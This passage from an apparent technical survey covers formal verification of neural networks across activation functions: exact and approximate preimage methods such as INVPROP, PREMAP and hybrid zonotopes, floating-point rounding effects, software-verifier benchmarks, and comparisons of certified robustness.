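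| Tanh | ½·ln((1 + y)/(1 − y)) | between −1 and 1 | y ≥ 0.9 means z ≥ 1.472 |

All four functions are increasing, so inverting the ends of an output interval gives the ends of the pre-activation interval. Isac and colleagues used the logarithms in sigmoid's inverse to define ln(x) in their decidability proof.

For ReLU, a positive output y means z = y, an output of 0 means z can be any number ≤ 0, and no z gives a negative output. These three cases describe the preimage completely, even though the preimage of 0 is a half-line instead of a single number.

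A limited range can settle a query immediately. Sigmoid outputs are always below 1, so a violation that requires a sigmoid to output 1.2 is impossible.

### An invertible function doesn't make an invertible network

Each layer also applies a weight matrix. A layer can be inverted for every output of its activation function only if this matrix is square and non-singular, meaning that every list of weighted sums comes from exactly one input. A digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores, so many images must share the same scores, whichever activation function it uses.

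The example network's hidden layer is invertible with LeakyReLU, since x1 = (z1 + z2)/2 and x2 = (z1 − z2)/2. The output layer loses information because it adds two numbers. For example, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.3) both give y = 1.

This doesn't prevent backward analysis, which looks for a set of inputs that can contain more than one point.

### Exact preimages need linear pieces

Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, describe how to compute the exact preimage when the activation function is piecewise linear. The bad outputs must form a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, written Cy ≤ d. The algorithm works from the last layer to the first:

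1. To go back through an activation function, consider each combination of branches separately. Substitute the linear function of each branch into the inequalities, and add the conditions under which those branches apply.
2. To go back through the weighted sums Ax + b, substitute them for the variables. The inequalities become CAx ≤ d − Cb. This doesn't require an inverse of A.
3. Repeat for each earlier layer, keeping the union of all the pieces.

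In the example network with ReLU, the bad outputs are y ≥ 2.5, and going backwards gives the following pieces:

| Signs | Condition on the pre-activations | Condition on the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| z1 > 0, z2 > 0 | z1 + z2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 ≥ 1.25 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 > 0 | z2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5 |
| z1 > 0, z2 ≤ 0 | z1 ≥ 2.5 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 ≥ 2.5 | impossible |

Within the box, x1 is at most 1 and both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at most 2. None of the pieces intersects the box, so the property holds. With LeakyReLU, the second condition becomes 0.1z1 + z2 ≥ 2.5, and the property still holds.

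ReLU's flat branch removes z1 from the second condition and z2 from the third, so those pieces extend without limit in one direction. According to Forets and Schilling, earlier methods couldn't handle unbounded pieces because they assumed a bounded input domain, bounded activation values or an activation function that is onto the reals. Sigmoid is bounded and LeakyReLU is onto, but ReLU is neither. A 1999 algorithm by Maire was otherwise very similar to theirs, though researchers used it with piecewise-linear approximations of sigmoid.

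As in exact forward analysis, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Forets and Schilling found that most pieces were empty on networks with many neurons per layer, but an algorithm still has to rule them out.

Computing a preimage can also answer questions that are hard to answer with forward analysis. Forets and Schilling trained a small ReLU network to imitate the parabola x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105. For the parabola itself, these inputs lie between 44.72 and 45.83 and between −45.83 and −44.72. For the network, they lay between 68.46 and 71.48 and between −80.88 and −77.35. The network therefore produced large outputs on both sides of zero, as the parabola does, but at the wrong inputs. Finding these intervals with forward analysis would have required guessing which inputs to check.

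### Sigmoid and tanh bend the preimage

Suppose the example network uses sigmoid and outputs of 1.47 or more are bad. The output is then bad when the neurons' outputs h1 and h2 satisfy h1 + h2 ≥ 1.47, a region with a straight boundary. Sigmoid's inverse turns that boundary into a curve in the (z1, z2) plane that passes through (1.02, 1.02) and flattens out towards z2 = −0.12 as z1 grows. No finite set of linear inequalities describes the resulting region exactly, and each additional hidden layer would bend its boundary again.

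The inverse also magnifies errors where the function is nearly flat. Sigmoid's inverse has slope 1/(y(1 − y)), which is about 1,000 at y = 0.999. The slope of the inverse is about 500 for tanh at y = 0.999 and 1,000 for ELU at y = −0.999. For sigmoid, an output range of 0.998 to 0.999 allows any z from 6.21 to 6.91, and a range of 0.998 up to 1 puts no upper limit on z. Rounding can make this worse by giving different inputs the same output.

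LeakyReLU's inverse magnifies errors by a factor of at most 10, or at most 100 if its slope on negative inputs is 0.01. It is therefore the only one of the four invertible functions whose inverse is well behaved everywhere, but it is also the only one that already had exact preimages.

### Narrowing intervals in both directions

Interval methods can go backwards through curved functions because they only need to invert the ends of an interval. After the forward pass, a backward pass removes values that can't lead to a bad output, so the next forward pass starts from smaller ranges.

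In the example network with ReLU, bad outputs are y ≥ 2.5 and the forward pass gives each neuron an output of at most 2. The search for a counterexample continues as follows:

1. Each neuron must output at least 0.5, because the other contributes at most 2. Hence z1 and z2 are both at least 0.5.
2. Since x1 is at most 1, z1 ≥ 0.5 requires x2 ≥ −0.5, and z2 ≥ 0.5 requires x2 ≤ 0.5.
3. With this smaller range for x2, neither neuron can output more than 1.5, so each must output at least 1.
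4. This requires x2 = 0. Both outputs are then at most 1, and their sum can't reach 2.5.

No counterexample exists. A single forward pass gave an upper bound of 4, so the backward steps remove most of the imprecision that intervals introduce by ignoring shared inputs. The same proof works for LeakyReLU and ELU because all the outputs involved are positive. For sigmoid with a limit of 1.47, the same procedure uses sigmoid's inverse in every round and finds a contradiction in the tenth.

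The number of rounds grows as the limit approaches the true maximum. For ReLU, a limit of 2.01 would take about 100 rounds. The method also depends on each neuron having few inputs. When a neuron adds up hundreds of pixels, a limit on the sum barely restricts any one pixel, because the others can usually make up the difference.

Forets and Schilling repeated an older experiment of this kind on a sigmoid network with two inputs, which outputs a high value when exactly one input is close to 1. In one case they required an output of at least 0.5 and restricted the first input. Computing backward and forward through the network proved that the second input is at most 0.41 and lowered the upper bound on the output from 0.94 to 0.86. The paper gives the first input's range as [0, 2], which must be a misprint, because inputs only go up to 1 and the network outputs about 0.78 at (0, 1), contradicting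 the bound of 0.41. A recalculation shows that the bounds fit a range of [0.8, 1].

They also tried using boxes instead of exact pieces when going backwards through a LeakyReLU network. This was about 100 times faster but gave a coarser preimage. For that test, they chose a one-to-one activation function and layers of equal size to keep the preimage bounded. In a robustness query, the input box already keeps the preimage bounded.

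### INVPROP adds the bad outputs to bound propagation

Linear relaxations account for shared inputs, so they should need fewer rounds than intervals. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, which uses this approach. It encloses the preimage between flat boundaries, and finds each boundary by minimising a weighted sum of the inputs over all inputs that lead to bad outputs.

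The difficulty is that the condition on the output comes at the far end of the network. INVPROP moves it into the quantity to minimise, using a Lagrange multiplier γ ≥ 0. To find how small x1 can be when y ≥ 2.5, it would minimise

x1 + γ(2.5 − y)

over the whole box. For a bad output, the added term is zero or negative, so the minimum is never larger than the smallest x1 in the preimage. With ReLU, the linear bound y ≤ x1 + 2 found earlier makes this expression at least (1 − γ)x1 + 0.5γ. Setting γ = 1 gives 0.5, so every counterexample has x1 ≥ 0.5.

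That restriction shrinks the range of both pre-activations from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2]. The new chords give y ≤ 1.6x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, whereas the original chords allowed an output of 3. The property therefore holds, and the proof didn't split any neurons.

INVPROP repeats this tightening for the neurons in every layer, because a tighter range in a later layer can now improve the range in an earlier one. Kotha and colleagues give the example of the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), where x lies between −2 and 2 and the output between 1 and 1.02. The constraints before the first ReLU allow its pre-activation to be anywhere in [−2, 2], and those after it allow anything up to 1.02. Both sets of constraints are needed to get the true range, [0, 0.01].

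The published formulas are for ReLU, but the multiplier doesn't depend on ReLU. The same two steps also prove y ≤ 2.5 for LeakyReLU and ELU, with their chords.

The largest gains were in control. For a simple moving object, Kotha and colleagues computed which positions and speeds would lead to a collision ten steps later. INVPROP took 18 seconds and produced an enclosure with 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method based on linear programs, took 43 seconds and produced one with 4,021 times the true volume. For a quadrotor, Kotha and colleagues claim an enclosure 257 times smaller than the earlier method's, but the volumes they list, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570.

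The gains for robustness were modest. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to αβ-CROWN and tested four ReLU digit classifiers on 50 images each. The number of proofs rose from 149 to 154, and from 48 to 54 on 116 of the harder queries for an object detector with 167,000 neurons. A small box around an image already limits the neurons' ranges, so the output condition narrows them less than in control problems, where the inputs can vary widely.

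INVPROP's main drawback is that its run time grows with the square of the network's depth if it tightens the bounds on every layer. The researchers therefore tightened only the bounds on the last two hidden layers of the object detector.

### PREMAP measures how much of the box is safe

A robustness verdict of "violated" is the same whether one input in the box is bad or all of them are. The volume of the preimage shows the difference, if a verifier can compute it. An enclosure like INVPROP's is unsuitable for this because it may also contain inputs that don't have the property. To guarantee that at least 90% of inputs are safe, a verifier needs an under-approximation, a set that contains only safe inputs.

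Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, compute both kinds. For an under-approximation, the method works as follows:

1. Use linear relaxations to bound the output by a linear formula in the inputs. Wherever the formula satisfies the property, the network does too.
2. Estimate from random samples how much of the true preimage this region misses.
3. Cut the part of the box with the largest gap in two, either at the midpoint of one input's range or at the zero of one ReLU neuron.
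4. Bound the output again on each half, adjusting the slopes of the lines to make the guaranteed region as large as possible. Repeat until the total volume reaches the target.

In the example network with ReLU, the stricter property y ≤ 1.5 fails on part of the box, because y can reach 2. The bound y ≤ x1 + 2 guarantees the property where x1 ≤ −0.5, which is 25% of the box. Cutting the box at x1 = 0 gives tighter bounds. On the left half, y ≤ (2x1 + 4)/3, which guarantees the property everywhere. On the right half, y ≤ 4(x1 + 1)/3, which guarantees it up to x1 = 0.125. The guaranteed share rises to 56.25%. The property actually holds on 85.9% of the box, and cutting the box where each neuron's input is zero would give this share exactly.

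The slopes in step 4 have a different purpose from those in α-CROWN, which chooses slopes to improve the bound at the worst input. A line that gives the best bound at that input may guarantee the property on only a small part of the box.

On networks that decide where to park a vehicle, an exact method took 3,175 seconds on average and described the preimage with 13 polytopes (bounded polyhedra). PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage's volume with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the exact method took 6,363 seconds, and PREMAP covered 90.8% in 10.8 seconds.

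The PREMAP experiments also show why it is useful to know what proportion of inputs satisfy a property, and not only whether all of them do. In one aircraft scenario, PREMAP proved in 5.6 seconds that the network gives the correct advice, "clear of conflict", for at least 90% of inputs. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, αβ-CROWN could only report that a property was false. PREMAP found two polytopes of inputs that satisfy the property, which together cover 94.9% of the preimage, the set of all inputs in the box that satisfy it.

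For a digit classifier at ε = 0.04, αβ-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage after three seconds. PREMAP's result doesn't answer the robustness query, because the 100% is estimated from samples, which can all miss a small set of counterexamples. Even an exact percentage would weight every input in the box equally, although attackers don't choose inputs at random.

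Zhang and colleagues tested only ReLU networks, but they note that the method extends to any activation function with linear bounds, which includes LeakyReLU, ELU, sigmoid and tanh. Cutting the input ranges works without change for these functions. The search is guaranteed to finish with a correct answer only for piecewise-linear networks with cuts at the neurons.

### Hybrid zonotopes store inputs and outputs together

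Another approach finds preimages without inverting anything. It uses the graph of a function, which is the set of all pairs of an input and its output. The same graph gives the outputs for fixed inputs and the preimage for fixed outputs.

Hybrid zonotopes can represent such graphs. Like a star set, a hybrid zonotope has a centre and direction vectors with coefficients. These coefficients lie between −1 and 1 and are linked by linear equations. A hybrid zonotope also has directions whose coefficients must be exactly −1 or 1. With m of these binary coefficients, one hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2^m polytopes, so a verifier can keep both branches of a neuron without storing them separately.

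Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, used them to compute exactly which states of a controlled system lead to an unsafe region in the next step, for ReLU controllers. The group extended the method to LeakyReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and to systems with nonlinear physics, in *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023). Each backward step has three parts:

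1. Build the graph of the controller, which pairs each state with the action the network chooses.
2. Enclose the graph of the physical system, which assigns a next state to each state and action.
3. Keep the combinations that agree on the state and action and whose next state is unsafe. Their current states form the preimage.

Whether an activation function is invertible makes no difference to how a hybrid zonotope represents it. A LeakyReLU neuron's graph consists of two line segments, which a hybrid zonotope represents exactly with one binary coefficient. The same is true of ReLU, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs. Sigmoid and tanh have curved graphs, so Zhang and colleagues enclose them in a chain of polytopes. Enclosing tanh between −π/2 and π/2 in four polytopes requires four binary coefficients, and a tighter fit would require more of both. The paper doesn't cover ELU, but the same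 construction would work, with a chain of polytopes for its exponential branch and a single segment for its linear branch.

A mixed-integer linear program checks whether the preimage of the unsafe region overlaps the system's starting states. If it doesn't, the system is safe for the number of steps computed. When the controller uses sigmoid or tanh, or the physics is nonlinear, an overlap doesn't prove the system is unsafe, because it may come from the enclosure rather than a real path to the unsafe region.

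## Do these properties survive in floating-point code?

The methods described so far prove facts about functions of real numbers. A deployed network usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant binary digits, and rounds the result of almost every operation. Rounding weakens most of the properties that distinguish the five activation functions and affects ReLU least.

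### What 32-bit rounding does to each function

Over the reals, sigmoid and tanh approach 1 without reaching it. Just below 1, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2^−24 apart, so any value within 2^−25 of 1 rounds to 1. Sigmoid gets that close at z ≈ 17.3 and tanh at z ≈ 9.0. ELU returns exactly −1 below z ≈ −17.3.

So none of the three functions is one-to-one in floating-point code. About a quarter of all 32-bit floating-point numbers lie above 17.3, and sigmoid maps all of them to 1. The preimage of 1, which is empty in exact arithmetic, therefore contains all of these inputs. This rounding can affect a label. If two output neurons use sigmoid and have pre-activations 18 and 20, the second has the higher score in exact arithmetic, but the scores tie in floating point.

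LeakyReLU also stops being one-to-one, but for a different reason. With a slope of 0.1, it maps inputs between −2 and −1.25 to outputs between −0.2 and −0.125. There are about 6.3 million floating-point numbers in the input interval but only 5.0 million in the output interval, so many inputs must share outputs. A slope of 1/8 would avoid this except for inputs extremely close to zero, because multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent.

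ReLU compares the weighted sum z with zero and returns either z or 0, so it adds no rounding error of its own. Rounding errors in z may push it to the wrong side of zero, but the two branches meet there, so the output changes by no more than z did.

Slopes are less reliable because a rounded function moves in small jumps. It has no useful derivative, and its Lipschitz bound may fail between close inputs. Near z = 2^−23, correctly rounded sigmoid jumps by 2^−24 between two inputs that are 2^−46 apart. The output changes about four million times as much as the input, although the exact sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4. Over longer distances, the exact function's bound holds if one rounding step is added, so a robustness radius computed from slopes needs a small allowance for rounding.

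The result also depends on which formula the program uses. Sigmoid equals both 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and (1 + tanh(z/2))/2. At z = −20 in 32-bit arithmetic, the first formula gives about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, but the second gives exactly 0 because tanh(−10) rounds to −1.

### A non-decreasing function that decreases

Interval propagation relies on the activation function being non-decreasing. Manino and colleagues show that rounding can destroy this property too. Their counterexample uses SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), a substitute for sigmoid that takes less computation. Its computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

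The larger input is 15 + 3s, where s = 2^−20 is the distance between neighbouring machine numbers just above 15. Evaluating the function at the machine numbers between the two inputs shows where it decreases.

| x | 1 + x after rounding | SoftSign(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + s | 16 | 0.9375 + 2^−24 |
| 15 + 2s | 16 + 2s | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3s | 16 + 4s | 0.9375 − 2^−24 |
| 15 + 4s | 16 + 4s | 0.9375 |

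Floating-point numbers are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it. Let s be the spacing just below 16. As x rises from 15 in steps of s, SoftSign's numerator, x, increases evenly, but its rounded denominator, 1 + |x|, sometimes stays the same and sometimes jumps. If a verifier evaluated SoftSign only at the ends of [15, 15 + 3s], its lower bound would be larger than its upper bound.

Rounding by itself never reverses the order of two numbers. Computed SoftSign can decrease as x increases because x appears twice in its formula and the two copies round differently. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) uses z once, so the computed sigmoid stays non-decreasing as long as the computed exponential does. The same is true of ELU. Tanh's definition uses z several times, so a program that evaluates it as written may have the same problem as SoftSign, but most programs call a library function instead.

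Library functions can also have small decreases. *A Practical Approach to Interval Refinement for math.h/cmath Functions* (2016) counts these "glitches" on several machines and lists one or two for tanh on some of them when the processor always rounds up or always rounds down.

### The exponential depends on the library

Sigmoid, tanh and ELU all need an exponential or a related function, which C programs take from the math.h library. According to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), the IEEE 754 floating-point standard only recommends providing such functions, but requires any that are provided to be correctly rounded, meaning that they return the exact value rounded to a floating-point number. The C99 language standard leaves the accuracy of these functions to each implementation.

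In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, Zimmermann (2020) tested two libraries on all 4,278,190,080 finite 32-bit floating-point inputs. The table gives the number of incorrectly rounded results.

| Function | GNU library 2.31 | Intel library |
|---|---|---|
| e^x | 170,648 | 250,299 |
| e^x − 1 as a single function | 12,920,601 | 539,655 |
| tanh | 118,674,314 | 164,068 |

The errors are tiny, at most two machine numbers for GNU's tanh and one for the rest, but results can differ between computers. Zimmermann found that two Intel processors gave different values for the exponential of about 32.56 with the same library, compiler and operating system, apparently because the library chose a different version of the function for each processor. A proof about a network's exact machine outputs on one computer may therefore not hold on another.

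Libraries have improved since then. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the GNU library had 21 correctly rounded 32-bit functions by February 2025, after its developers integrated code from CORE-MATH, a project for correctly rounded functions. A paper of the same title (Zimmermann, 2025) gives 31 by August of that year, and the update a year later (Zimmermann, 2026) reports more in both the GNU and LLVM libraries.

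How much correct rounding slows a function down depends on the hardware. *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (2026) found that correctly rounded functions were only a little slower than ordinary ones on a graphics processor with fast 64-bit arithmetic, but much slower on one with slow 64-bit arithmetic, because they compute almost entirely in 64-bit.

### Checking the code itself

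Software verifiers analyse a program instead of a mathematical model of the network, so they can account for number formats and the order of operations. To test them, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in C. Each problem is a program with a condition on its inputs and a claim about its outputs. The claim is true in 450 problems and false in 462.

Of these problems, 57 concern single activation functions: three for ReLU, five for ELU, eight each for sigmoid and tanh, and the rest for six other functions. LeakyReLU isn't included. Typical claims are that the function never decreases, that it stays below a given line, that it is symmetric, or that applying its inverse to the output gives back the input. All 57 come from properties of the functions over the real numbers, but only 44 hold in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

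The group established the true answers for these problems by checking every 32-bit input. This is practical for a function of one variable, and even a claim about two inputs, such as "never decreases", can be checked by comparing neighbouring numbers. The answers assume a correctly rounded library, so some could be wrong for a program whose library rounds differently.

Eight software verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time per problem. On average, they returned correct verdicts on 11% of the 912 problems, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

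| Verifier | All 912 problems: correct / incorrect | 57 activation problems: correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 23 / 33 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 27 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 19 / 36 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 11 / 0 |
| CPAChecker | 37 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 / 12 | 8 / 4 |
| 2LS | 14 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 / 0 | 4 / 0 |

For the activation problems, the averages are 25% correct and 16% incorrect. Manino and colleagues publish the verdicts by category, not by function, so the results can't show whether tanh is harder for these tools than ReLU.

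The incorrect verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer are all false alarms. CBMC must have reported violations for at least 45 of the 57 activation properties, although only 13 are false. It treats the result of most library calls as an arbitrary number, sometimes limited to a plausible range. If the exponential can return any number, almost any claim about sigmoid seems to fail. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it reported false properties as true. All ten concern ReLU networks that encode logical formulas.

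Supplying the library's source code should remove the need to guess. The researchers tried this with two libraries, MUSL, whose results aren't always correctly rounded, and CORE-MATH. The following totals combine the verdicts of all eight tools on the whole benchmark.

| Library code supplied | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 793 | 225 |
| MUSL | 716 | 95 |
| CORE-MATH | 718 | 103 |

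Errors fell by more than half, but correct verdicts also fell, partly because the tools had more code to analyse. CBMC and Pinaka benefited most. With MUSL, Pinaka's errors dropped from 82 to 5, and its correct verdicts rose from 115 to 123. UAutomizer stopped giving verdicts at all, and CPAChecker went from no errors to 17. Some of those 17 may be accurate reports about MUSL, since the reference answers assume correct rounding. ESBMC's three new errors were real mistakes, because running its counterexamples produced no violation.

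Whole networks were much harder than single functions. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about single layers but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. For small recurrent networks with tanh or SoftSign, tools gave correct verdicts on 5.9% of problems and incorrect verdicts on 3.8%. For ReLU networks from the neural network verification contest, which have only 64 to 512 neurons, the rates of correct verdicts were 3% and 0%. Verifiers that work with real numbers can handle some networks with more than a million neurons.

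The benchmark has helped developers find mistakes. The 2023 version of ESBMC gives 295 incorrect verdicts on it. The 2024 version, released after *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) drew attention to such errors, gives none. The 2025 version solves 231 problems but gets ten wrong, and the 2026 version solves 114 with no errors.

### What real-number verifiers can do about rounding

A property proved for exact real arithmetic can be false for the deployed network, even with ReLU. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming. They darkened images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, then searched for counterexamples in five implementations of the same networks. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases. CROWN, which is incomplete, avoided these particular errors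 because its looser bounds couldn't prove any of the darkened digit images robust.

A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its intervals are guaranteed to contain the result in exact real arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that these intervals also contain the machine's result if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the machine. If the order differs, the machine's result may fall outside the intervals.

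The order of additions matters because floating-point addition rounds after each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, since 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware may add in a different order on each run. Accounting for every order is probably impractical, since Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. Symbolic methods such as CROWN are also affected, because they evaluate their final formulas in some particular order.

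A verifier has several ways to deal with this, each with a cost:

- Follow the deployed program exactly, including its precision, rounding and order of operations. This makes bound propagation sound for that program, but the proof no longer covers other hardware or a faster algorithm for the same layer. For sigmoid, tanh and ELU, the verifier must also widen its bounds by the library's largest error.
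- Use exact fractions throughout. Jia and Rinard point out that the result then applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which they knew of no deep learning library offering. Exact fractions also can't represent most values of the exponential.
- Restrict weights and neuron outputs to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each sum to the nearest allowed value removes the error completely. The network then needs training under this restriction.
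- Prove a margin larger than the total rounding error. This lets the verifier keep working with real functions, but it needs a guaranteed limit on the error, and that limit may be loose for a deep network.

The example network with sigmoid easily has the needed margin, since its output in real arithmetic stays at least 0.0079 below 1.47. If the library's exponential is off by at most one machine number, the network's few rounded operations change the output by less than a millionth in total, so the property also holds for the 32-bit program. In a deep network, later layers can magnify early errors, and Jia and Rinard call it "extremely challenging" to find a tight bound that is valid for both the verifier and the deployed program. They also warn against proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, because the difference may not cover the error.

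## How much does the choice change what can be proved about robustness?

A fair experiment would change only the activation function, but this isn't fully possible because training with a different function produces different weights. A verifier may then prove more images robust on one network because more of them really are robust, because the margins between scores are larger, or because fewer neurons are unstable. The SLiR results of Kern and colleagues have this problem.

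Giving the networks identical weights, as in the small example network, doesn't make the comparison fair either. Tanh is a rescaled sigmoid, so every tanh network has an equivalent sigmoid network with different weights. If a trained sigmoid network is less robust than a trained tanh network, the difference must come from training, because both kinds of network can represent the same functions.

Provable robustness can differ even among networks with the same activation function. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared ten copies of a small image classifier on each of two datasets, varying only the random seed and stopping training at the same test accuracy (99.4% for handwritten digits). The share of 100 images that αβ-CROWN could prove robust still varied greatly from copy to copy. If an experiment trains only one network per activation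 function, the differences it finds may therefore come from the random seed.

The 2021 verification contest included a benchmark meant to show how the activation function affects certification, but the results couldn't isolate that effect because the networks differed in both depth and radius. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the ReLU network had eight hidden layers and a radius ε of 0.015, while the sigmoid network had six hidden layers and a radius of 0.012.

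### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Accuracy under attack is the percentage of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack has searched the box around each one. This percentage can be too high because the attack may miss counterexamples, and certified accuracy can be too low because the verifier may fail to prove a true property. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) explains that the true percentage lies between the two.

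In one example, an attack showed that at most 48% of the inputs to a digit classifier could be robust. One verifier proved 22% robust, and combining it with a faster verifier raised this to 36%. The network was the same, so the 14-point gain came entirely from the change in verification.

Saturated neurons can make accuracy under attack misleading. Suppose a classifier assigns the first label when sigmoid(kx) is above 0.5, which for any positive k is exactly when x is positive. If the reference input is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, then x = −0.2 is a counterexample.

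The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack, computes the slope of the score at the reference input and moves each coordinate by ε in the direction that should make the label change. With k = 1, it moves the input to −0.2 and succeeds. With k = 100, sigmoid receives 30, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds its output h to 1. The computed slope, k·h(1 − h), is then 0, so the attack leaves the input unchanged. The classifier looks robust, although its decision boundary hasn't moved. Interval propagation avoids this mistake because it covers every input from −0.2 to 0.8 and computes an output range from almost 0 to 1.

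Researchers call this gradient masking. It affects tanh in the same way, since tanh has slope 1 − h². Saturation can also produce real robustness if the neuron stays on the flat part of its curve throughout the box. Gradient masking arises when the neuron is on a flat part of the curve at the reference input but reaches a steep part elsewhere in the box.

*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) proposes saturating the last hidden layer as a defence, by pushing its sigmoid or tanh outputs so close to their limits that the gradients vanish. This stops attacks that follow the gradient, but it doesn't prove that there are no counterexamples. An earlier paper, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017), had found that saturated sigmoid and ReLU networks resisted plain FGSM, but that a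 slightly modified version with a more stable gradient estimate was still highly successful.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks trained on voting data. The networks often gave one label a probability of exactly 1. The cause was again floating-point rounding, and modifying the attack's loss function overcame it.

### One set of queries, different verifiers

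*Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König's 2025 doctoral thesis at Leiden University, contains the broadest comparison of verifiers across ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. The comparison covers eight complete verifiers and 79 image classifiers from earlier research, with 100 images per network. The main results use ε = 0.012 and a limit of one hour per query. The table gives the number of proofs on the digit classifiers for the three verifiers that solved any sigmoid or tanh queries.

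| | ReLU, 2,500 queries | Sigmoid, 600 queries | Tanh, 600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 2,143 (86%) | 272 (45%) | 291 (49%) |
| MN-BaB | 2,025 (81%) | 272 (45%) | 0 |
| VeriNet | 1,675 (67%) | 544 (91%) | 527 (88%) |

ReLU networks appear much easier to verify than sigmoid networks with αβ-CROWN, but harder with VeriNet. Both tools were tested on the same sigmoid networks, so αβ-CROWN's low count on them reflects the tool rather than the activation function. MN-BaB's count for tanh is zero because the program returned an error on every tanh query.

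The ReLU percentages also cover a different mix of networks. König tested 25 ReLU digit classifiers without pooling layers, but only six with sigmoid and six with tanh. Six of the ReLU networks have sigmoid and tanh counterparts with the same layout and training method, but the published totals combine them with the other 19. Separate results for the 18 matched networks would allow a much better comparison.

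On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, αβ-CROWN proved 61 of 2,500 ReLU queries, 66 of 600 sigmoid queries and 3 of 600 tanh queries. The tanh figure is low mainly because the tanh networks weren't robust. The verifier found counterexamples for 494 of the 600 queries.

All eight verifiers accepted ReLU networks. Marabou accepted sigmoid networks but solved none of the queries on them. König concludes that non-ReLU networks are "strongly under-supported". These experiments used tools from around the 2022 contest. Support has since improved, as αβ-CROWN's results in the 2026 contest show.

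A smaller experiment from control also makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation function from that of the verification tool. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) compares networks that mark out a safe region for a controlled system. All had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The safe regions were of comparable size, and the networks differed most in verification. However, the researchers verified the ReLU networks with their own specialised method and the others with the general-purpose solvers dReal and Z3. In a spacecraft task, they proved the ReLU network safe within four hours, whereas the tanh network violated the safety condition, so no verifier could have proved it safe.

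### The same layout, training and verifier

In a more closely matched comparison, Han and Kim trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They then tried to verify 1,000 images with αβ-CROWN at ε = 2/255, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

They also tested linearity grafting, which replaces the activation function of selected neurons with a straight line. A verifier needs no relaxation for a straight line, so these neurons add no error of their own. The method works as follows:

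1. Train the network with adversarial examples.
2. Give each neuron a score, which is the width of its pre-activation range multiplied by its largest absolute weight into the selected neurons of the next layer. A high score means that errors in this neuron's bounds can strongly affect the next layer.
3. In each layer except the last, select the 15% of neurons with the highest scores from among the 80% that are most often unstable. For the last layer, use instability alone.
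4. Replace each selected neuron's function with a line γz + ω, and continue training, with γ and ω as adjustable parameters.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 80.13% | 63.00% | 36.7% |
| ReLU, grafted | 73.16% | 57.17% | 51.6% |
| Sigmoid | 62.39% | 50.82% | 41.5% |
| Sigmoid, grafted | 60.38% | 48.06% | 43.1% |
| Tanh | 65.59% | 52.15% | 40.2% |
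| Tanh, grafted | 63.10% | 50.43% | 46.1% |

Before grafting, the ReLU network is well ahead in accuracy, both ordinary and under attack, but last in certified accuracy. It may well be the most robust of the three networks, with many robust images that αβ-CROWN couldn't verify. After grafting, ReLU is first on all three measures.

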